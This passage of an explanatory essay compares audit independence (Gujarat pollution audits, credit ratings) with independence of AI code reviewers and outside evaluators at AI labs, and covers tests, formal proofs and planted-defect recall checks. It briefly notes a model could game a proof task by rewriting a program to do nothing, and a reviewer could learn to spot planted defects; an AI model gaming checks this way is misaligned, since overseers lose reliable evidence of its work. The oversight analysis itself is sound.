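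Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. There were safeguards on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could disqualify those that filed false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a much stricter limit than the EU's ten years.

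Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

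- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. They re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
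- **Bonuses.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without having warned the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the pollution the colleges measured in both groups.

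Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. If so many plants had really been just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

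The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, from 29 per 100 readings to roughly 5. But for particles, 39 percent of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where they had been assigned at random. The result therefore can't be explained by better auditors signing up for the better-paid work. The firms knew how to take readings, so lack of skill doesn't explain their false reports elsewhere.

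Pollution also fell. When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, they were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power much more often when readings were over ten times the limit than when they were slightly above it, which fits this pattern. Part of the estimated fall was due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was borderline statistically significant.

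Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced $7,300 per plant in benefits from cleaner air and water. They call both figures tentative.

### Why the experiment can't say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all four parts of the package and the other plants got none, so the comparison measures only the parts' combined effect. The results could look the same whether the re-checks caused the whole effect and random assignment caused none of it, or the reverse. Testing every combination of the four parts would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to separate the parts.

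The effect of each part may also depend on the others. With re-checks alone, a plant could still choose its auditor, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment with no minimum price might leave auditors unable to afford the measurements. A higher fee without re-checks would let the auditor invent the numbers and keep the money, or pass some of it back to the plant. If the parts do interact this way, no fixed share of the credit can be assigned to each.

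The bonuses started a year after the other changes, so their effect can be partly separated. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old system. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But the researchers did not randomly choose who got bonuses, and something else could have changed at the same time. Reports were also more truthful in the first year, before any bonuses, so the other parts of the new system must have had some effect.

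Rotating auditors can't have been enough by itself, because the old system in Gujarat already made plants change auditors every three years, and false reports were common. Each new auditor also wanted to be hired, and so needed to please the plant. In 2002, three former chairmen of the SEC urged Congress to require rotation of audit firms, but Congress ordered a study instead. Gujarat shows that rotation can fail if the client still chooses the auditor. It doesn't show that the chairmen were wrong, because an accounting firm has more reputation to protect than a small pollution auditor.

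The Gujarat regulator changed its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It adopted random assignment and re-checks, which were part of what the experiment had tested, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Nobody knows which part produced the benefit, so a partial version may not keep the full benefit. India's national government issued its own rules in August 2025. They also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

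Financial audits would be harder to reform in this way. A college can measure the same smokestack again ten days later, but an accountant re-checking the value of a long-term contract has to judge the same uncertain future as the first auditor. Learning a large company's books also takes time, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year.

### Credit ratings, where the issuer still pays

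Companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds usually pay a credit rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower chooses the agency, much as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors under the old system.

After the financial crisis of 2008, in which many highly rated mortgage investments collapsed, American authorities changed some of the ways credit rating agencies operate, but borrowers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that they would earn something even if the borrower disliked the rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services they could sell. The Senate had voted to have a public board assign agencies to certain complex investments, but the final law called for a study of the idea first.

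Strobl and Xia (2011) tested whether this matters by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Standard & Poor's charges the companies it rates, while the much smaller Egan-Jones charged investors. They checked whether the gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider for companies that could bring Standard & Poor's more business, such as those with a lot of short-term debt, which have to borrow again soon and will need more ratings. Higher ratings from Standard & Poor's alone might only have reflected a more generous scale.

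The gap between Standard & Poor's and Egan-Jones's ratings was wider for those companies. A more generous scale at Standard & Poor's can't explain that, because it would raise every company's rating. Comparing the two ratings also rules out anything about a company that both agencies judged the same way. But if Standard & Poor's sincerely thought short-term debt less dangerous than Egan-Jones did, the ratings would have differed in the same direction. Strobl and Xia used several measures of how much business was at stake, which makes that explanation less likely but not impossible.

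Griffin and Tang (2011) found a similar difference inside a single agency. Duflo and colleagues report that the agency's surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings of complex debt investments, judged those investments more accurately than the new-business team, which was closer to customers. The gap between the two teams' judgements also predicted which investments the agency would later downgrade. The agency therefore had the knowledge to give better ratings than it did.

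## Applying audit independence rules to AI providers

Audit independence rules mostly target auditors who have a reason to keep quiet about a problem. An AI reviewer may never find the problem, and rules about who pays the reviewer don't address that unless they also cover the model the reviewer uses.

### Six audit rules translated

| Rule | Version for AI review | Financial stake | Shared errors | Leniency |
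|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual services | Whoever sells a customer the author model can't also sell it reviews | Mostly removed | Reduced only if the new reviewer runs a different model | Ends reviews in the original session |
| Fee cap | Spending on the author model can't exceed a set share of spending on reviews | Reduced | No effect | No effect |
| Rotation | The customer changes review companies every few years | Reduced | Reduced only if the model changes too | Reduced only if the model changes too |
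| Assignment | Someone other than the developers and the seller picks the reviewer | Reduced | Reduced if the pool includes different models | Reduced if the pool includes different models |
| Re-checks | A different reviewer repeats a random sample of reviews | Reduced if pay depends on the result | Exposed, unless the re-checker shares them | Exposed |
| Disclosure | The seller names both models and its stake in each | Visible | Risk partly visible | Risk partly visible |

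A **ban on dual services** would stop a provider from reviewing code for customers who also use it to write code. As in American audit law, the provider could still sell reviews to other customers. But a business whose developers use Claude Code, Codex and Copilot would have to turn down reviews from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and would probably hire a specialist. If that specialist runs on Claude, Claude would still be reviewing code that Claude wrote, and Anthropic would still earn money from both jobs. The ban would therefore have to cover the model that does the review as well as the company selling the review.

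An independence rule for AI providers would also have to cover repairs. Gupta (2025) recalls in *Software Needs An Independent Auditor* that users of Greptile, the review company Gupta co-founded, often asked for the product to fix the bugs it found, but the company declined. If a reviewer writes the fix, its next review covers its own work.

The European fee cap limits an auditor's other fees to 70 percent of its average audit fee. Suppose a team pays one provider $10,000 a month for its coding agent and $3,000 for reviews. If reviews count as the audit, the team could spend only $2,100 a month on the agent. To keep spending $10,000 on the agent, it would have to buy about $14,300 of reviews a month. The cap would therefore give the provider a reason to sell unnecessary reviews.

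**Rotation.** A team that writes code with Claude Code could replace Anthropic's Code Review with Greptile and still have its code reviewed by a closely related model. According to Anthropic's customer page *Greptile builds truly agentic code review with Claude Agent SDK*, Greptile ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Rotation is also less useful here because a model in a fresh session carries over no past approvals that could bias its review. A team that later left Greptile would lose the coding standards and knowledge of its code that Greptile stores. Greptile's *There is an AI Code Review Bubble* argues that review products are harder to replace than coding agents. Keeping the product and changing its underlying model would be less disruptive and do more to reduce shared errors.

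A reviewer can also lose its independence without the customer changing anything. In December 2025, Cursor agreed to buy Graphite, which sold code review, and by early 2026 Cursor's agents were running inside Graphite, according to Vazquez-Elsayed's *Your AI Coding Agent and Code Reviewer Shouldn't Be the Same Company*. A team that had signed up with Cursor to write code and Graphite to review it went from two suppliers to one. SpaceX then bought Cursor, so a team writing code with Grok and reviewing it with Graphite ended up in the same position. A contract could let the customer leave without penalty if the reviewer's owner changes.

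Vazquez-Elsayed works for Tenki, a rival that reports finding 84 of 122 planted bugs in its own benchmark, compared with 39 for Cursor and 4 for Graphite. Because the bugs were planted, the benchmark can't measure whether Graphite is more lenient with code written by Cursor's agent, so it provides little evidence about independence.

**Assignment.** The plants in Gujarat wanted lenient auditors. A software company usually wants to know about its bugs, but a developer facing a deadline may prefer a reviewer that posts few comments. The company's security team could stop developers from choosing their own reviewer by having software assign one at random from several models. GitHub could do this for everyone whose code it hosts, but it isn't neutral because it sells Copilot.

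Greptile's Model Inversion assigns a model that didn't write the pull request to review it. It identifies the author from commit records, titles and branch names, so it fails if these labels are missing or if two models wrote the code. The other model may also be the weaker reviewer, as GPT-5.5 was when it rewrote Claude's programs.

Code is easier to re-check than smoke or company accounts because a second reviewer can examine exactly the same version months later. Suppose a team re-checks 40 of its 200 pull requests a month and finds six serious defects that the first reviewer missed. That suggests the first reviewer missed about 30 in all 200, plus any that both reviewers missed. The team can make this estimate without knowing whether the cause was money, training or leniency. But the estimate will be too low if the re-checker runs on a model that tends to miss the same defects. The seller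 will also have little reason to improve unless the result affects its pay.

**Disclosure** is the easiest of the six to adopt, and it would let customers apply the others themselves. A useful disclosure would name the exact models that wrote and reviewed the work and say whether the reviewer can see the original conversation. It would also let researchers count same-model reviews. Names alone can mislead, though, because near-identical models can have different names, as with those from Google and Writer.

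### What the independent reviewers argue

Greptile and CodeRabbit sell code review, and both cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to argue that the company that wrote the code shouldn't review it. Gupta imagines that Greptile also sold a coding tool called GrepIDE. He asks whether Greptile's reviewer could catch the bugs in code written by GrepIDE, and whether it would be as strict with that code as with code from a competitor's tool. These questions are close to DeAngelo's distinction between finding a breach and reporting it.

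On ability, Gupta argues that two products from one team would make similar mistakes because they would share ways of searching code and instructing models. Gupta compares this to cloud computing, where many Amazon customers pay another company to monitor their systems because Amazon's own monitoring tends to fail when its other services do. On willingness, Gupta argues that a coding tool looks better when reviewers comment on it less, so the team might unintentionally make its reviewer more lenient. Gupta concedes that the same pressure could instead lead the company to improve the coding tool.

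An audit firm can still provide some other services to a company it audits, such as tax work, so Gupta overstates the law by saying that all of them are banned. The evidence for banning the rest is weak, which also makes Enron a less decisive precedent than the marketing implies.

The argument about ability also applies to Greptile. According to Caridad, its main reviewer is usually a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models from those companies also write most of the code it reviews. Gupta (2025) defended this arrangement in *AI Code Review* three months before making the comparison with Enron. Gupta argued that a model starts each request with no memory, so it reviews its own code as if for the first time, and that Greptile and the coding agent Devin take different steps and gather different context, like "two distinct cars that just happen to have the same engine". Gupta also pointed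 out that human colleagues have similar brains, training and knowledge of the company.

A fresh session removes the earlier conversation but leaves the training in place. The comparison with people is partly fair, since the students who wrote missile programs for Knight and Leveson also made some mistakes in common. The point about different steps is harder to judge. Caridad later found that models seemed worse at reviewing their own code, but he tested the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex rather than Greptile's product, so the result doesn't show how much Greptile's own steps would have helped.

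CodeRabbit argued for independent code review in June 2026, the day after SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. In *The more AI writes the code, the more review needs independence*, Xu and Ye (2026) note that Cursor's Bugbot reviewed code by default with Composer 2.5, which belongs to the model family Cursor uses to write code. They also cite an analysis in which the pass rate for generated code was 9 to 17 percentage points higher when models from the same family tested it than when the testing was independent. CodeRabbit itself uses several models and can keep working if one developer's service fails. But Xu and Ye don't describe any rule that stops the model that wrote the code from also reviewing it, so a customer who hires a separate company for review may still have the same model doing both.

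Both companies gain if buyers accept this argument, as Gupta acknowledges: "we sell an AI code reviewer, so take what you will from this". Independent reviewers also have a conflict of interest, because they need to report enough problems to justify their fees. Those that run on Claude or GPT also depend on Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell competing reviews and could raise prices or restrict access. There is no public evidence that either has used this power to soften a review.

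### The case for a single provider

An accountant who also does a client's taxes may learn something useful for the audit, and an AI provider can have a similar advantage. Suppose the developer at the online shop told the coding agent that the payment company expects whole yen. The agent failed to account for this and multiplied the amount by 100, and the pull request doesn't mention the requirement. The provider could easily give its reviewer the developer's instructions without the agent's reasons for the multiplication. An outside reviewer could use the same instructions, but the customer would have to connect the two products and share more confidential material with a second company.

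A single provider also has nobody else to blame. If separate companies sell the coding agent and the reviewer, and a bug charges a customer ¥200,000 for a ¥2,000 item, the agent's seller can say that the reviewer should have caught the error, and the reviewer's seller can say that it didn't write the code. This advantage matters little unless the contract makes the provider fix missed defects for free or pay for the damage. Those costs would offset some of the provider's interest in making the author model look good.

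Outside review can also cost more. Suppose a team's 200 pull requests a month contain 40 serious defects, and having an outside provider review them costs $300 a month more than using the original provider. On the likelier reading of Caridad's results, a different model would find 8.9 percentage points more of the defects, so the team would catch about 3.6 more a month at $84 each. On the other reading, the advantage is 2.6 points and each extra defect costs about $290. Either price is reasonable for payment code, but perhaps not for an internal tool that three people use. The team would also have to negotiate another contract and complete another security assessment.

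One company can also use different models to create and audit the work under a single contract. GitHub, for example, could promise that a Copilot review never runs on the model that wrote the code. GitHub would still have a financial stake in both products, but customers would get some protection from shared errors.

### Who stands in the investors' place

Financial audits protect investors, who rely on accounts they didn't prepare and an auditor they mostly didn't choose. The managers may want the auditor to overlook a problem. By contrast, a company that buys code review for its own use gets the findings itself, suffers if the code fails, and can switch reviewers with some effort. It therefore has much less need of a law to protect it from its own choice of reviewer.

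However, other people also depend on the code. An error in it can overcharge the shop's customers, who never see the review or learn which model reviewed the code. Patients whose records are stored by a hospital's software are in a similar position, as are companies that install an open-source package. These groups are the closest equivalent to investors. Within the company, the engineers who will maintain the code for years may also need protection from a manager who wants to release it this week.

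A review is therefore most like an audit when someone uses it to reassure an outsider. Suppose the shop tells a bank that an AI reviewer found no serious defects in its payment code. The shop now wants a clean result, much as Enron's managers did, and the bank has good reason to ask who chose the reviewer and which model it ran on. The bank has no such reason if the shop only uses the review to decide what to fix. A rule for reviews that outsiders rely on would cover the first situation without restricting developers who want a quick second look.

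### Grading independence

An auditor can be independent of the client in one way and closely tied to it in another. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit of an AI system from 0 to 3 on three separate questions:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the audited system? | Who could alter the evidence undetected? |
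|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before anyone commits to them |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays it | No component that learned from data | Nobody, unless the secure hardware fails |

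An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved good result needs only one weak point to exploit. A regulator's auditor gets a 0 if it uses the same model as the system it audits, because it may miss whatever that system missed.

On this scale, an outside company that reviews Claude's code with the same Claude model scores 2 for control but 0 overall. Copilot can score at most 1, because Ghanem and Al-Bander treat an undisclosed model as a shared one. An outside reviewer with a different model could score 2 overall, but not if it relies on the coding agent's report that the tests passed. That evidence comes from the agent itself, so it scores 0. The reviewer can avoid this by running the tests itself and keeping records that the provider can't change.

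To show what the grades might be worth, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often an audit would both find and report a fault that the audited system missed:

chance of reporting × chance of catching × (1 if the necessary records exist, otherwise 0)

In their example, an agent checks invoices, and the company's internal audit team checks its work with a second agent from the same model family. They assume that each agent misses 10 percent of faults, that 90 percent of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, and that the team reports 60 percent of the faults the second agent catches. The second agent then catches 9.9 percent of the faults that the first one missed, and the team reports 5.9 percent. These figures apply to two of the four kinds of fault they consider. The second agent catches none of the other two kinds, because they assume that finding those faults requires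 tamper-proof records, which the team doesn't have.

None of these percentages comes from a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that the 5.9 percent could range from 2.0 to 15.7 percent if the shared causes account for 80 to 95 percent of misses and the team reports 40 to 80 percent of what it catches. For reviewers from different families, they assume a shared portion of 46 percent, which they derive from Kohli's panel of nine judges, who were comparing sentences rather than auditing. The calculation also leaves out false positives and anything the human auditors might find themselves.

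The assumptions also affect the practical advice. In the model, an outside firm that uses the same AI model family finds and reports only 8.9 percent of the missed faults in its worst case. An internal team finds and reports 51.6 percent if it combines several vendors' AI models with a fixed rule checker and tamper-proof records. This suggests that using different AI models matters far more than using a different company.

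Measured correlations between models are lower than Ghanem and Al-Bander assume for the same family. If a reviewer misses 10 percent of faults and its error correlation with the author is ρ, the chance that it catches one of the author's missed faults is

0.9 × (1 − ρ)

With Gorbett and colleagues' average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, a same-family reviewer catches 58 percent of the missed faults and a different-family reviewer catches 67 percent. If an outside firm reports 90 percent of what it catches, as Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, and an internal team reports 60 percent, then an outside firm using the same family reports 52 percent of the missed faults and an internal team using a different family reports 40 percent. The internal team reports more once the same-family correlation rises above about 0.51, which is plausible for two copies of one model.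 A buyer therefore can't tell whether to pay first for an outside firm or a different model family without measuring the correlation for the models involved.

A single grade also hides large differences. Audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0 to 51.6 percent in the worst case, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades. They describe their suggested minimum grades for high-risk systems as placeholders until someone has measured real audits.

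### Outside assessors at AI companies

The comparison with financial audits fits better when outsiders examine the AI models themselves, because the public depends on a developer's safety claims but has no say in who checks them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of audits for the leading AI developers, with four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them. The highest level requires them to rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do. The proposal borrows much of its design from financial auditing, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the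 US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain work from such a system.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify how companies manage AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it covers auditors' impartiality but not models they share with the client or tampering with evidence.

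Anthropic has agreements with several evaluators, on different terms. In September 2026, it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, so it depends on a product of the company it evaluates. Because it helps other businesses adopt AI, a damaging report could hurt its own sales. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

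A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out a stricter test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that accepts donations. Six METR employees received equipment and desks at Anthropic. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto their reports. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

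METR's earlier work had less protection. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions. But a veto can affect a review even if it is never used, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

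In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR publicly disagreed on one important point, as it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the public got the verdict without the evidence. The public version of Anthropic's report had said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Working from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers can learn that METR disagreed,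 but they have to trust its judgement about much of the evidence.

Critics doubt METR's independence for other reasons. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant. It also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The October terms, announced a month later, prevent Anthropic from blocking a report but don't make METR a regulator.

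OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months and secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Short pilots can recreate the problem that DeAngelo described, because an assessor who hopes to be invited back risks losing that chance by publishing an embarrassing report.

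OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. The developer still chooses its assessors under these private agreements, much as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment.

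### Whether any rule requires a different reviewer

No law or standard yet appears to require a different company or model to review AI-written code. Xu and Ye would have every reason to mention one, but they advise customers to separate writing code from reviewing it "ahead of any mandate".

The nearest thing Xu and Ye cite is SOC 2, a framework from the American accountants' professional body that many companies ask their software suppliers to meet. They say its section on managing changes prevents whoever writes a change from also approving and releasing it without independent review. On that description, a company would still have separated writing from approval if a human colleague approved Claude's code after reading a review by Claude.

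Rules for auditing AI systems also focus on people and organisations. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which has required independent bias audits since 2023 but defines independence only by the auditor's ties to the parties involved. Britain's 2026 guidance for public-sector AI recommends testing by people outside the project team, but they could still use the model being tested to do the testing. The European Union's AI Act requires some systems to be assessed either internally or by an outside body, but does not specify what the assessor's tools may share with the system. Until such rules change, a company that wants a different model to review its code has to select one in the product's settings or negotiate for one in the contract.

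## Checks that depend less on who the reviewer is

A team that can't choose its reviewer's model, or doesn't trust any available reviewer, can still run tests, ask for a mathematical proof, measure how much its reviewer misses, or make the provider pay for errors the reviewer misses.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. The comparison is impartial, but somebody has to supply the expected answer. In the yen example, the coding agent expected a ¥2,000 purchase to produce a charge of ¥200,000, so its faulty code passed.

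*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) measured the effect of having a model write code before tests. Tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of only 14 percent, significantly lower than that of tests the models wrote independently. The model apparently uses the code as evidence of what the program is supposed to do.

The problem is real but easy to exaggerate. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) criticises an earlier study for attributing every test that passed on buggy code to the bug. Most of those tests also pass once the bug is fixed, because buggy code behaves correctly on most inputs. For example, a test of a purchase in dollars passes with or without the yen error, so it doesn't depend on the error but can't detect it either.

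Teams often judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The agent's yen test runs the faulty line, so that line counts as covered. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was a good guide to how well a test suite found bugs when the model had generated the tests from correct code, but not when it had generated them from buggy code.

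A team can reduce the problem by having the tests written from the request, in a session without access to the code. If the same model writes them, it may still make the mistake of treating yen as if they had hundredths. A test is safer if its expected answer comes from outside the model. For example, the shop could make a ¥2,000 purchase in the payment company's test system and check the amount on the receipt.

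### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover all of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library already had at least one short program, called a harness, that passes the random data to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a harness into a proof:

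1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For code in C and C++, it adds checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash.
2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement to prove. The statement is that the program finishes normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
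3. Claude writes a proof in a language called Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel, the part of the software that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it.

If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, and the software generated a new statement for the patched version. A model could cheat by rewriting the program so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. The developers discouraged this by penalising patches and logging them for auditing.

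The proof checker Rocq would reject a faulty proof whether Claude or a professor wrote it, even if Claude had also written the library. The customer therefore doesn't need to trust the proof's author. The proofs were too long for people to review line by line, at about 180 million lines in total and about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

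The proofs cover 239 harnesses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens data of any length, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes. If another program opens 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice, only 24 are left for the second read, but the library compares the request with the original 64 and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The proof is still correct because the harness never reads twice.

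In 29 of the libraries, the harnesses used an average of 22.1 percent of the functions that other programs can call. Lim and colleagues built new harnesses that turn the input into any permitted sequence of calls, and these used 89.3 percent. Nobody has yet proved that the new harnesses never crash. That is harder to prove because the proof has to cover arbitrarily long sequences. The researchers released the new harnesses as challenges, and running them as ordinary fuzz tests has already found new bugs.

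A related tool, called a solver, searches for an input that breaks the code. Blain and Noiseux used one on programs that reserve memory for *n* whole numbers of four bytes each. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, the total is 4,294,967,300 bytes, which is too large for a 32-bit number and wraps around to 4, so the program reserves only four bytes. Six widely used analysis tools missed 88 of 90 flaws that the solver had proved. The comparison favors the solver because it leaves out any flaw that only the other tools could find.

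### Somebody has to write the specification

The yen code doesn't crash, so a proof that it never crashes would be correct but wouldn't rule out the error. To do that, the specification (the statement to prove) must require the amount charged to equal the displayed price. If the author model writes the specification, it may instead require the amount sent to equal the displayed price multiplied by 100. The faulty code meets that requirement, so the checker will accept a proof that it does.

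*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, shows how easily a specification can go wrong. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean, another proof language, accidentally includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

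That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement unless the checker has a bug, as Lean's has had. A true statement that is weaker than the reader assumes is more dangerous. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a buyer who sees only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it does.

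Proofs about a program also leave out the software it runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The test found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. A passage quoted on jmason.ie's page of the same title (2026) reports no memory errors in the program itself across 105 million runs.

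In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications. Their employer sells verification services, but Succinct, a company with different interests, had a similar experience. Its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the definitions on which everything else relied were harder to write than the proofs. The effort did expose an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics.

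Much of the specification for ordinary business code is unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. All four still rely on a language model to find the bugs, so its blind spots matter again.

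### Planting defects to measure recall

A customer can measure a reviewer's recall without knowing anything about its model. The customer copies some ordinary pull requests and plants 50 defects in the copies. A hidden test for each defect confirms that it breaks something. The customer then orders reviews as usual and compares the comments with the list of planted defects. If the reviewer finds 35 of the 50, its estimated recall is 70 percent. With 50 defects, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 81 percent, so this test can't distinguish a reviewer that finds 35 from one that finds 39.

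Recall also gives an estimate of how many defects are still in the code. If the same reviews find 21 defects that nobody planted, there are probably about 21/0.7 = 30 such defects, so about nine remain.

This assumes that natural defects are as easy to find as planted ones, but they often aren't, as Mahmud found with chip designs. If the reviewer catches only half of the natural defects, there are 42 in all and 21 remain. The difference in difficulty may be largest for defects that the author model itself tends to miss.

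A reviewer could also learn to recognise planted defects. If a script makes them all, by swapping "greater than" for "less than" or deleting a single check, they have a recognisable style. Nearby comments may still describe the old behaviour, and the version history may even show that the line changed an hour before the review. A provider that trained its reviewer on many such tests could raise the reviewer's score without making it better at finding natural defects, and might not realise it.

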